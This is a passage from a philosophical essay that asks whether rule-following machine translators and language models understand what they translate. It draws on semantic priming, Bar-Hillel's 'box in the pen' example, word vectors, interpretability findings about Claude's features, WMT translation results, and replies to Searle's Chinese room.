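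The students took 855 milliseconds on average to say yes to associated pairs and 940 to say yes to unassociated pairs. The difference averaged 85 milliseconds and was more than 30 milliseconds for eleven of the twelve students. In a second experiment, twelve other students judged whether two strings were of the same kind, both words or both non-words, and were 117 milliseconds faster on associated pairs.

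Psychologists call this effect semantic priming, and the first word is the "prime". The effect is one of the more dependable findings in psychology. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) found it in data from 25,163 people across 19 languages, although its size varied between languages. *Depth of spreading activation revisited* (McNamara and Altarriba, 1988) argues that priming can also cross two links, so that "lion" speeds up recognition of "stripes" through "tiger". Earlier researchers had found this two-link effect only when people read the second word aloud.

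None of these tasks requires anyone to understand a sentence, or even to think about what the words mean. Meyer and Schvaneveldt pointed out that if memory stores associated words close together, finding "bread" could make "butter" quicker to find before the reader has retrieved the meaning of either.

Words can also be related in meaning without usually bringing each other to mind. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* describes experiments by Manuel Perea and Eva Rosa with such pairs. The first word primed the second when it appeared at least 83 milliseconds earlier, but not when it appeared 66 milliseconds earlier. At the shortest gap only association seemed to help, which suggests that the fastest part of the process depends on which words people have learned to connect rather than on what the words have in common.

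### Spiders, roaches and other bugs

A word's associations can interfere with understanding a sentence. "Bug" can mean an insect or a hidden microphone, but someone who hears about bugs in the corner of a kitchen has no need to think of spies. It would help if the rest of the sentence kept the wrong meaning from coming to mind at all.

At first the evidence suggested that context could keep the irrelevant meaning of an ambiguous word from coming to mind. In 1975 David Swinney and David Hakes asked people to listen to sentences and press a button when they heard a word beginning with a certain sound. People were slower if the word came just after "bugs" than if it came just after "insects", presumably because they were dealing with two meanings of "bugs", insects and hidden microphones. The delay disappeared when the sentence mentioned spiders and roaches first.

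Swinney came to suspect that this test measured people's responses too late. In 1979 he had people listen to the sentence about spiders, roaches and other bugs, and showed them a string of letters on a screen the moment "bugs" ended. They had to decide whether it was a word. They accepted "ant" faster than an unrelated word like "sew", but they also accepted "spy" faster. When the word appeared a few syllables later, only "ant" had an advantage.

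Different listeners might simply have picked different meanings. Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, therefore used words with a common meaning, which at least three-quarters of people thought of first, and a rare one. If people try the common meaning first and stop when it fits, the rare one should never come up in a sentence that favours the common one. In their second experiment, 64 students listened to sentences that favoured one meaning or the other. The table shows how many milliseconds faster the students accepted a related word than a matched unrelated one.

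| Meaning that fits the sentence | Word on screen relates to | Immediately | 1.5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common meaning | 34 | 29 |
| Common | Rare meaning | 34 | −3 |
| Rare | Common meaning | 25 | −1 |
| Rare | Rare meaning | 72 | 52 |

Both meanings were active at first in every case, even when the sentence favoured the common one. After a second and a half, only the meaning that fitted the sentence had any effect. Onifer and Swinney think the choice may take much less time, because Greg Simpson found no trace of the unsuitable meaning after 150 milliseconds. They acknowledge that several earlier attempts to detect more than one meaning had failed.

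In *Lexical and sentential priming in competition*, Hernandez and colleagues describe the traditional interpretation of these results, which divides comprehension into two stages. Activation first spreads automatically from each word, and the reader or listener then fits the word into a larger structure. If this is right, the idea of money may be active for a fraction of a second even in a listener who takes "bank" to mean a riverbank and never notices another meaning.

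### Warm bread with socks

Researchers can also record the brain's response to a word while people simply read. Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, showed people 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A quarter of the sentences, chosen at random, ended with a word that was grammatical but didn't fit. Eleven people read mildly odd endings, such as "He took a sip from the waterfall", and twelve others read much odder ones, such as "He took a sip from the transmitter".

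The odd words produced a negative voltage, called the N400, that began about 250 milliseconds after the word appeared and peaked at about 400. It was larger for "transmitter" than for "waterfall", and it appeared in every participant who read the very odd endings. To check that the N400 wasn't just a response to surprise, Kutas and Hillyard had nine more people read sensible sentences that sometimes ended in a word printed in much larger letters. Those words produced a series of positive voltages instead.

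Later work found that most words produce an N400 of some size, and that it is smaller when the word is easier to predict. According to *Measuring brand association strength with EEG*, a single preceding word is enough to reduce it. "Sock" produces an N400 after "dog" but "cat" does not, and the response shrinks as the association between two words gets stronger.

The N400 is good evidence that earlier words affect how the brain processes later ones, usually well within half a second, but weaker evidence that the brain has understood the sentence. In *Brain Potentials During Sentence Verification* (1983), Ira Fischler and colleagues had people judge sentences about simple categories, some of them with "not". The last word produced a larger N400 in true sentences like "A robin is not a tree" than in false ones like "A robin is not a bird". The response seemed to depend on whether the two nouns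 were related, regardless of the "not", although the participants judged the sentences correctly. This may be partly because it is strange to say that a robin isn't a tree. In 2008 Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg used more natural negative sentences and found that the response did depend on whether the sentence was true.

### Is the halo felt?

The association version of the argument would be the same as the felt-quality version if the halo consisted of feelings, but Hofstadter says that most of the halo is unconscious. The experiments on ambiguous words fit that. Onifer and Swinney write that all of a word's meanings are briefly activated, but that people can't detect this by introspection and become aware of only one. However, their students only judged words and recognised sentences. The experimenters didn't ask them whether "bugs" had made them think of spies.

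Masked priming is a more direct test. The experimenter flashes a word, called the prime, for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately covers it with a jumble of shapes so that people report seeing no word. If the prime still speeds up the response to a related word, its associations have apparently become active without the person being aware of what caused them. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes a classic experiment by Anthony Marcel, who covered some primes with a pattern, obscured others with a flash of light and left others visible. The primes covered by the pattern still helped people recognise related words.

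Psychologists have argued about such results ever since. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes*, a review by Markus Kiefer, finds convincing evidence that people process the meaning of masked words. *Testing the attentional boundary conditions of subliminal semantic priming* reports that other researchers think a person has to see a word and intend to read it before its meaning becomes available. *Replication Unreliability in Psychology* mentions that people may instead learn to connect a particular masked word with a particular button, and then press the right button out of habit, without using the word's meaning.

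It is also hard to prove that nobody saw the prime. Experimenters usually ask people to guess the hidden word, and conclude that it was invisible if the guesses are no better than chance. But a short or unreliable test can easily miss people who see a little. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, a review mainly about masked grammar rather than masked meanings.

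The effects can also be tiny. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, published in 2026, tested whether a masked word in one language helps people recognise its translation in another. A Portuguese prime sped up the response to the English word by about 14 milliseconds, which the researchers call negligible. They found no reliable effect from English to Portuguese or between Portuguese and Chinese. Masked priming probably occurs, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one experiment.

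Everyone in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiment sees the word "bread", so the question about the halo doesn't depend on masking. The question is whether people also feel "butter" becoming easier to read, and probably few do.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James proposed that every definite image or word in the mind has a "fringe" around it, a faint sense of how it relates to other things and of where the thought came from and is going. He sometimes called this a halo too, but unlike Hofstadter's halo, James's is something people feel. He thought we should speak of a feeling of *if* and a feeling of *but* as readily as a feeling of cold. When we try to remember a forgotten name, the gap in our mind has a definite character, since we can reject the wrong names at once.

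James's fringe is an early version of felt understanding, so people who doubt that such a feeling exists will also doubt the fringe. But even if James is right, the fringe and the halo differ. James defined the fringe as the influence of a faint brain process on thought. That process might be the spread of activation through thousands of links, while the person feels only a vague sense that a word belongs. In that case, a single feeling would stand for many associations, most of which would not be felt individually.

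Readers can also have the feeling when a sentence makes no sense. James had read a newspaper report in which the birds filled the treetops with their morning song, "making the air moist, cool, and pleasant". He thought many readers would have let this pass because the words belong together. Birdsong and cool air both go with early morning, and it takes a moment to notice that one doesn't cause the other.

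Association and qualia are separate proposals, although they may be connected in people. "Spy" became easier to recognise for people who were thinking about insects, yet as far as anyone knows they felt nothing about spies. This shows that a web of associations can be active without a matching experience. Someone who argues that a translator has no associations therefore has to look at how it works, and can't rely on its having no feelings.

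### The box and the pen

The birdsong sentence suggests a more serious problem for the association version. Words can be closely associated and still be in a relation that makes no sense, and the relation usually matters a great deal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the standard example in 1960, when he argued that fully automatic high-quality translation was impossible. Little John, a small boy, has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English speaker realises that this pen is a playpen. A translator into French has to realise it too, because a playpen is a *parc* and a writing pen is a *stylo*.

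Suppose a translator chooses between the two meanings of "pen" by adding up associations. Each other word in the sentence activates each meaning to some degree, and the translator picks the meaning with the higher total. The activation strengths below are made up.

| Word | Link to writing pen | Link to playpen |
|---|---|---|
| box | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| in | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the, was | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

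The writing pen scores higher, so the translator wrongly uses *stylo* for the pen that holds John's toy box. The obvious remedy is to score the other words in the story too. If "little" adds 0.1 to the writing pen and 0.3 to the playpen, and "toy" adds 0.1 and 0.6, the totals become 0.8 for the writing pen and 1.4 for the playpen, which is the correct sense.

But consider what happens if the sentence is "The pen was in the box". It contains exactly the same words, so the totals are the same. Without the story, the translator chooses the writing pen in both sentences, and with the story it chooses the playpen in both. Either way it gets one of them wrong, since it is the writing pen that fits in a toy box. Different strengths wouldn't help. If *w*(*i*, *s*) is the strength of the link from word *i* to meaning *s*, the total for that meaning is

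*A*(*s*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *s*),

and a sum doesn't depend on the order in which we add its terms.

The brain may not simply add the strengths of the links. In *Interaction of Dual Primes in Lexical Decision*, Sungaila showed people two primes at once and got results that didn't fit simple addition. But any rule that considers only which words are present, and not how they are arranged, has the same difficulty. Taking the strongest link or multiplying the strengths would also give the same answer for both sentences.

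A person has to use the sentence structure to tell that the pen contains the box in the first sentence and the box contains the pen in the second. The person also has to know roughly how big things are. A toy box might be 60 centimetres long and a playpen a metre across, while a writing pen is about as thick as a finger, so only a playpen can contain the box. In the second sentence the pen has to fit inside the box, which a playpen can do only if it is folded up, but a writing pen fits easily.

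Using sentence structure without knowing the sizes of objects works no better than using associations without structure. For example, a rule in the style of the Georgetown demonstration could translate "pen" as *parc* (playpen) after "in the" and as *stylo* (writing pen) otherwise. This rule gets both of our sentences right, but it wrongly chooses *parc* in "The ink was in the pen". Adding up associations would easily get that sentence right, because "ink" is strongly associated with writing pens.

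A defender of association can add the missing information to the network. Quillian's networks already had different kinds of link, for example to distinguish what a thing is from what it has, and we could link "playpen" to "about a metre". But then something has to find out from the sentence which object is supposed to be inside the other and compare their sizes, so the strength of the links no longer decides the answer.

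Bar-Hillel's example shows that associations aren't enough for understanding, but it doesn't refute the three-part argument, which claims that they are necessary. It also suggests what associations might be for. A programmer who wants to deal with boxes and pens can list the relevant sizes in advance. A reader who opens a novel has no such list, and has to recall the sizes without also recalling a great many irrelevant facts, such as who first patented the ballpoint and what playpens cost. Associations may do much of this selecting in people, which would make them necessary for understanding at a normal reading speed. But a translator that found the relevant facts in some other way, however slowly, would not obviously understand any less.

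## Whether association separates people from machines

According to premise 2 of the association version, a rule-following translator lacks the associations that words call up in people. This is true of the IBM 701, but the premise covers every rule-following translator. A language model contains a great many learned connections between words, so if it also works by rule, the premise is doubtful.

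### Bank tellers and beginners' Russian

In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman argued that people have two systems of reasoning. The associative system relies on similarity and on which things have occurred together in the past. The rule-based system applies rules, such as those of arithmetic or logic, in the same way to any subject.

Sloman's main evidence is that some problems draw people towards two contradictory answers at once. In an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this, but wrote that a little creature in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that she couldn't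 be just a bank teller. Sloman adds that people are aware of the steps when they apply a rule, but only of the answer when they rely on association.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had made a similar distinction in 1988. Someone in their first month of Russian remembers the rule for a case ending and applies it, while a fluent speaker just says the word. Smolensky thought the fluent speaker's mind works like a neural network, which consists of many simple units with connections of different strengths. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the strengths of the connections, adds up the results, and sends out its own signal. Training changes the strengths. He thought that rules about words and concepts describe such a network only approximately, and that equations for the activity of its units describe it exactly.

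Machine translation has moved almost entirely from systems that work by rule to systems that work by association. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* still includes an entry that relies on crossing dictionaries and translating rules, but most of the entries around it use language models. If "by rule" and "by association" were mutually exclusive, these models would be grouped with people, and the three-part argument would apply only to outdated systems.

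### The gymnasium

Some philosophers have answered Searle in roughly this way. In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought this was because it uses the wrong kind of program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the brain transforms vectors (lists of numbers, such as the activity levels of a group of neurons) rather than applying rules to sentences. Andy Clark took a similar position in *Microcognition* (1991). He accepts that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thinks Searle was wrong to extend this to neural networks, which can have the "variable and flexible substructures" that Schank's rules lacked.

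The Churchlands also doubted that anyone can tell what a complicated system understands by imagining it at work. They compared Searle to someone who tests the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves by waving a magnet in a dark room, and who declares the theory false when the room stays dark. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but nobody can wave it fast enough to make them visible.

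Searle's reply to the neural-network argument appeared in the same issue of *Scientific American*. He imagines a gymnasium full of people who speak only English. Each does the work of one part of a neural network, and together they produce perfect answers in Chinese, though none of them understands a word of it. He adds that a single person could do all their calculations one after another, so the case reduces to his original Chinese room.

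The Churchlands answered that a gymnasium is far too small. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, with around a thousand connections each, so Searle would need 100 trillion people, one for each connection. They thought an accurate simulation on that scale might really be a brain, though a slow and peculiar one.

As with the systems reply, the ignorance of the people in the gymnasium doesn't show that the whole network understands nothing. David Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would know all about firing and releasing chemicals to their neighbours, but they would wrongly think it absurd that this could add up to someone who understands English.

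In another version of Searle's thought experiment, the man in the room opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes that copies a Chinese speaker's brain. His ignorance of Chinese hardly matters in this version, since he only controls the flow of water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle then has to rely on our intuition that water pipes don't understand anything.

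The gymnasium does show, though, that people can run a neural network by rule. The scores for the two meanings of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example stood for the strengths of associations, but someone who knew no English could look them up, add them and pick the larger total. A language model also works on numbers, but on a much larger scale. A model with 100 billion connection strengths needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, without stopping, Searle's man would take more than 6,000 years to produce each one.

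A person doing a language model's calculations by hand would follow instructions that don't include what the numbers stand for, so the model translates by following rules. Those rules are arithmetic, and nobody wrote any of them about Chinese. Each step of the calculation follows a rule, and together the steps translate by association.

A system of weighted connections can also learn something very like a rule. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, cites a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on sums that wrap round, as 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network at first memorised its examples, but later came to use a general method that nobody had programmed, which amounts to turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher first noticed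 this sort of sudden change after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

To establish premise 2, we therefore have to look at what a machine's rules do, not just point out that it follows rules.

### Pencils, cots and pens

A language model first divides text into words and pieces of words, called tokens. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token has its own vector, whose numbers start out random. Training adjusts these numbers, along with the connection strengths, to improve the model's predictions of the next token. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors.

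Real vectors have thousands of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. The made-up vectors below have three, which measure how closely a word relates to writing, how closely it relates to small children, and how big the thing it names is.

| Word | Writing | Small children | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| pencil | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| cot | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| toy | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| pen | 6 | 4 | 3 |

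A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + *u*₃*v*₃) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of *u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃². The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For "pen" and "pencil" it is

(6 × 9 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 1) / (√61 × √91) = 69 / 74.5 ≈ 0.93.

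For "pen" and "cot" it is only 0.64, so "pen" by itself is closer to the writing sense.

The model then changes each vector according to the words around it, using a mechanism called attention. Suppose "toy" appears earlier in the text, and attention simply averages the vectors for "pen" and "toy". The new vector for "pen" is (3, 7, 2.5). Its similarity to "pencil" falls to 0.66, and its similarity to "cot" rises to 0.90. Keller and Eisenmann describe the same kind of change in "bat", which may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier. This is a bit like how Swinney's listeners settled on the right meaning of "bugs".

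A plain average, like a sum of associations, ignores the order of the words. Language models avoid this fault by including information about position, so how much one word contributes to another can depend on where both words are. They also repeat the process through many layers, with further calculations in between. "The box was in the pen" and "The pen was in the box" therefore lead to different vectors. A model still has to learn from its training text that playpens are bigger than toy boxes, but it can store that information and use it.

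### The opposite of "small"

Hofstadter complains that translation programs go from words to words without passing through ideas, and this could be true of a program however many links it has between words. The complaint would be easier to answer if language models had something between the input and output words that stayed the same when the words changed.

Researchers have found patterns of activity, called features, that seem to do this. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and pictures of the bridge. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it only weakly. Another feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, a grouping quite close to what Hofstadter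 meant by a halo.

A feature might accompany mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model does. To check, the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form. The model wrongly replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature did affect the output.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined translation more directly by tracing how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness, opposites and largeness. Other features, specific to each language, indicated which language the sentence was in and helped determine whether the answer was "big", *grand* or 大.

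The researchers then altered these parts separately. When they replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a word for "small" in the language of the sentence. When they replaced the activity for "small" with activity for "hot", it gave a word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. It would be hard to explain why the same replacements worked in all three languages if the model had stored a separate list of opposites for each.

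The shared features had more direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The sentences were also very short, and the researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, "from words to words" describes their findings poorly and fits the Georgetown program much better.

### Fan fiction and rubber ducks

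In his 2018 essay, Hofstadter also said he saw no reason in principle why machines shouldn't one day translate jokes, novels and poems well. But he thought they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like ours, and that this was still extremely far away.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives some idea of what has happened since. Its organisers have people translate new texts, collect machine translations of the same texts, and ask annotators to mark the errors in both. They then group translations whose scores they can't reliably tell apart. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was in the top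 group for only six of 15, although the organisers had chosen harder texts. The best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other machines in 14 language pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) notes that Google Translate, which Hofstadter had tested, scored below language models on every task.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions, with some complications. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examines some of the 2024 translations and finds that machines now beat the human translation on accuracy, but that rankings depend on the scoring method. Automatic measures can also mislead. In 2025 they ranked one system first in all but one language pair, but the human annotators rated it considerably lower.

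Literary texts were the easiest category in 2025, but this is weaker evidence against Hofstadter than it seems, because the English text was two chapters of a single amateur story from a fan fiction website. That is very different from Yang Jiang's writing or a novel in verse. The best systems also still had trouble with grammatical gender in some language pairs, the same problem that caused the difficulty with his towels and her towels.

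Translators have found subtler problems. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once received a Spanish document in which Google Translate had turned an insurance plan called HIP into a hip with asthma. ChatGPT got this right when she tried it in 2025, but it translated "rubber duckies" literally in an English advertisement that asked people to imagine water pollution as the toys. Years earlier, her colleague from Mexico City had found the literal version bizarre because rubber ducks don't have the same place in Mexican culture, and they had settled on "toys". The translator Daniel Hahn gives the example of *T'es fatigué, toi?* ("Are you tired?"), which in the novel he was translating also showed that two characters had become less formal with each other.

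In these cases, a translator has to consider what a phrase will bring to readers' minds. ChatGPT seems to have missed or ignored some associations, but a human translator who had never lived in Mexico might have done the same. Translating "duck" literally in one case does not show that a machine has no associations at all.

Hofstadter largely changed his mind. In a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that the progress of AI frightened him. He had expected thinking to require loops, in which activity feeds back on itself, and was astonished by how much networks could do while passing signals in only one direction for each word. He still had some doubts, and that summer he criticised a text that GPT-4 had written in his name, which he thought sounded nothing like him.

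His change of view raises a question about his forecast, though it isn't evidence about what happens inside language models. If machines translate well, then either they have ideas, emotions and experiences, or good translation doesn't need all of these. The bridge and opposites examples are some evidence that machines have ideas, at least in a modest sense, but not that they have emotions or experiences. The simplest conclusion is that most translation needs something like ideas but not emotions or experiences, although the best literary translation might be an exception.

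### Sixty-four flower beds

The writer Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have undermined Searle's argument. Wright thinks Searle's claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the programs of the time. But a language model places "tiger" close to other words for fast and dangerous animals, and he argues that its vector serves much the same function as a person's knowledge that tigers have stripes and eat meat. Wright sets consciousness aside and proposes that understanding is processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand.

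Kim is more cautious. Kim thinks the Chinese room persuades people because they picture a fixed rulebook in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated squiggles. Neural networks don't fit this picture. One network, trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal map of the board. The language model Llama 2 developed a map of where places are in the world. Models trained on text and models trained on pictures also seem to arrange concepts in similar ways. A 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that much of the overall similarity disappears after a statistical correction, but concepts that are neighbours in one model still tend to be neighbours in another.

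Kim doesn't claim that any of this refutes Searle or proves that language models understand. A system can track something without understanding it, as a thermostat does with temperature.

This caution seems right, because Searle never said that the entries in his rulebook were unrelated. A book that produces perfect answers to every question about a story would need a lot of structure, and even Schank's scripts connected ordering a meal with paying for it. Searle could also put all the numbers from a language model into the rulebook, and the man would still learn no Chinese by doing the calculations. Wright and Kim have replaced a misleading picture of the rulebook, but this makes the argument about the man neither stronger nor weaker.

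Their evidence counts much more strongly against premise 2 of the association version. A language model has learned links of different strengths through which one word affects how it processes others, and some of its features connect the same idea across languages. If that is what association means, a rule-following translator can have it.

The obvious objection is that these are still only relations among symbols. The Othello network's map tracks what is on each of sixty-four positions, but the same map would fit a game with the same rules in which two gardeners took turns planting red and white tulips in sixty-four flower beds. Nothing in the lists of moves determines whether they are about discs or tulips. Similarly, a text-only model may place "apple" near "pear" and far from "bandana" without anything connecting "apple" to apples.

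Wright anticipates this objection and replies that many models can now process images. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer and a recipe for apple pie. Searle would say that the camera only supplies more numbers, as he did about the robot. But that disagreement is about grounding, and it would be the same if the model's only association were between apples and the word "apple".

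A defender of premise 2 can instead specify which associations people have. Ford's point was that words should call up one's own memories, and a language model has no memory of eating a hamburger. But that is a difference in experience rather than in association, and the defender has to explain why understanding the word "hamburger" requires that experience. Someone who has only read about hamburgers has no such memory either, and can still work out why the customer left without paying.

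## Knowing that one understands

When people complain that a machine doesn't know what it's saying, they may mean that it isn't aware of what its words mean, that it doesn't know whether it understands them, or that it can't tell when it has made a mistake. A person can have one of these abilities without another, but they usually occur together, so it is easy to treat them as a single ability and call it meta-level awareness.

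Suppose a sign on a museum door reads "Closed on Mondays". You are aware of its meaning if you realise that the museum won't open on Monday. That thought is about the museum, and you can have it without thinking about yourself or even the words. Knowing that you understand the sign is a thought about yourself, which you may not have until a friend asks whether you understood it. If you misread "Mondays" as "Sundays", find the door locked on a Monday, and go back to check the sign, you are monitoring your errors.

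The man in the Chinese room has all of this in English but only some of it in Chinese.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Is he aware of what the words mean? | Yes | No |
| Does he know whether he understands them? | Yes | Yes |
| Can he notice mistakes in his answers? | Yes | Only slips in following the rules |

If the man in the Chinese room leaves a stroke out of a character, he can compare it with the rulebook and correct it. But if a misprint in the rulebook makes him answer that the customer ate the waiter, he will hand over that answer without noticing the mistake, just as Dneprov's mathematicians handed over a garbled word.

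He judges his own understanding correctly in both languages, so that kind of monitoring works. He doesn't know that he understands Chinese, but only because he doesn't understand it, and nobody can know something that is false. We would have to establish that he doesn't understand Chinese before we could say that he lacks this knowledge, so the lack can't be our reason for thinking that he doesn't understand.

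Awareness of meaning poses a similar danger. If being aware of what a sentence means is the same as understanding it, then premise 3 is true, but premise 2 only repeats the conclusion that the translator doesn't understand. Defenders of the argument have to mean something more by "awareness", such as conscious awareness, and explain why understanding requires it.

### Seeming not to understand

Searle thinks the man can simply tell that he doesn't understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as finding it "quite obvious" that he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories, and as urging philosophers to "always insist on the first-person point of view".

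Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objects to the inference that the man in Searle's story doesn't understand Chinese because he seems to himself not to. People who don't know Chinese usually feel lost and also give silly answers or none. The man feels lost but answers perfectly, so we can conclude that he doesn't understand only if we let his feeling overrule his answers. Hauser calls this step "objectionably theory dependent". Behaviourists explain the mind in terms of behaviour, and functionalists in terms of what mental states do. Neither gives a person's own report that much authority, and an experiment meant to refute them can't rest on the assumption that they are wrong.

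Hauser suggests that the man may understand Chinese unconsciously. He also suspects that anyone who could memorise such a rulebook and run it in their head would become aware of what the symbols meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared Searle in a later paper to Descartes, who could clearly imagine existing without his body and wrongly concluded that he could exist without it.

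Searle replied to this sort of objection in 1988. He said that the story is there to remind us that manipulating symbols is different from understanding them, and that the argument doesn't depend on his inclination to say that he doesn't understand Chinese when perhaps he does. Hauser answers that Searle's reasoning is circular, because Searle uses the story to support the claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics, then uses that claim to defend the story when people doubt it.

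Hauser is right that people can be wrong about what is going on in their own minds. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can't see an object, yet when they have to guess where it is, they point to it far more often than chance would predict. But there is plenty of evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese besides what he says about himself. If we show him the Chinese word for "hamburger" and ask him to point to what it names, he can't, and Robinson's hungry man never presses the green button.

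The perfect answers may mean that running the program has created someone else who understands Chinese. This is the virtual-mind reply, and Hauser's objection adds little to it.

The objection is stronger when a machine reports on itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes asking ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words. It replied that it did, but when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it replied that it did not truly understand meaning as humans do. The encyclopedia points out that these answers are inconsistent, and that a machine that answers questions while denying that it can understand them won't pass for a person. But ChatGPT had been trained on a great deal of writing from both sides of this debate, and could have produced either answer whether or not it was true. If we shouldn't infer that the man fails to understand just because he says so,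 we certainly shouldn't infer it about ChatGPT.

### Meaning without awareness of it

Hauser's suggestion that the man might understand unconsciously makes sense only if understanding can be unconscious. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) complains that Searle never considers this possibility. On Dennett's reading, Searle claims to be discussing meaning but is actually discussing "what it is like to be you (and to understand Chinese)".

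Dennett bases this on a concession by Searle, who accepts that silicon chips might control a robot's behaviour exactly as a brain would, but says that the robot "might be a total zombie". On this view, the robot could find its way home, discuss the journey and warn you about ice on the steps without giving you any reason to think its words meant anything to it. Dennett asks how Searle then knows that every human brain produces meaning. Perhaps only right-handed people's brains do, and left-handers' brains control their bodies in the same way without producing meaning. Asking the left-handers wouldn't help, because they would give the same answers either way.

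This is the background to Dennett's charge that Searle confuses meaning with consciousness of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because it is in a room that it calls by that name. Like the photograph of Turing, the sentence gets its subject from what caused it and not from anyone's opinion of it, including the robot's. The sentence could therefore be about the robot even if the robot had no opinion of it.

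It isn't quite fair to call this a confusion on Searle's part, since he argued for a link between meaning and consciousness when he defended the Connection Principle. But that principle doesn't require anyone to be aware of their own understanding. Searle also says the computer's problem isn't that it lacks information about what its symbols mean, so he gives little support to premise 3 of this version.

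Dennett's position is more extreme than his objection requires. He thinks no mental state has meaning in itself, and that a person's thoughts are about things only in the sense that we can interpret them that way, as we can a machine's states. Someone who finds this hard to believe can still accept that meaning is different from awareness of meaning.

### The sign on the museum door

Suppose that a defender of the argument drops consciousness and says that people can't understand anything unless they understand that they understand it. This sounds plausible when we think about the museum sign, but consider what it requires:

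1. You understand "Closed on Mondays".
2. You understand that you understand "Closed on Mondays".
3. You understand that you understand that you understand "Closed on Mondays".

Under the defender's rule, you can't do anything on the list without also doing the next thing, and the list has no end. Each item is a different thought, and most people lose track by about the fifth. Nobody could do everything on the list, so nobody would understand the sign.

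The defender can stop the regress by applying the rule only to words. To understand the sign you must be aware that you understand it, but you merely *have* that awareness and don't need to understand it. This is like Harman's reply about Mentalese, that we have our thoughts rather than understand them. Some theories of consciousness similarly say that a state is conscious if the person has a suitable thought about it, which needn't be conscious itself. But once the defender allows that you can be aware of your understanding without a further thought about that awareness, we can ask why you must be aware that you understand the sign in order to understand it.

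Alternatively, the defender can say that you don't have to think any of these thoughts, as long as you would agree with them if asked. People know in this sense that 4,000,001 is greater than 4,000,000, although most have never thought about it. There are endlessly many such facts and this does no harm, so the list is harmless too. But this reply weakens premise 3, which now requires only the *ability* to judge one's own understanding, and some people who understand language seem to have little of that ability.

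A two-year-old will often fetch her other shoe when her father asks her to. She may never have wondered whether she understands anything, and she probably couldn't answer if he asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we credit toddlers and dogs with a limited understanding of language, and that we may apply more relaxed standards to them than to adults. Toddlers do understand much less than adults. But if the girl brings the right shoe, it is hard to see what her understanding of that request lacks, and harder to see how being able to comment on it would help.

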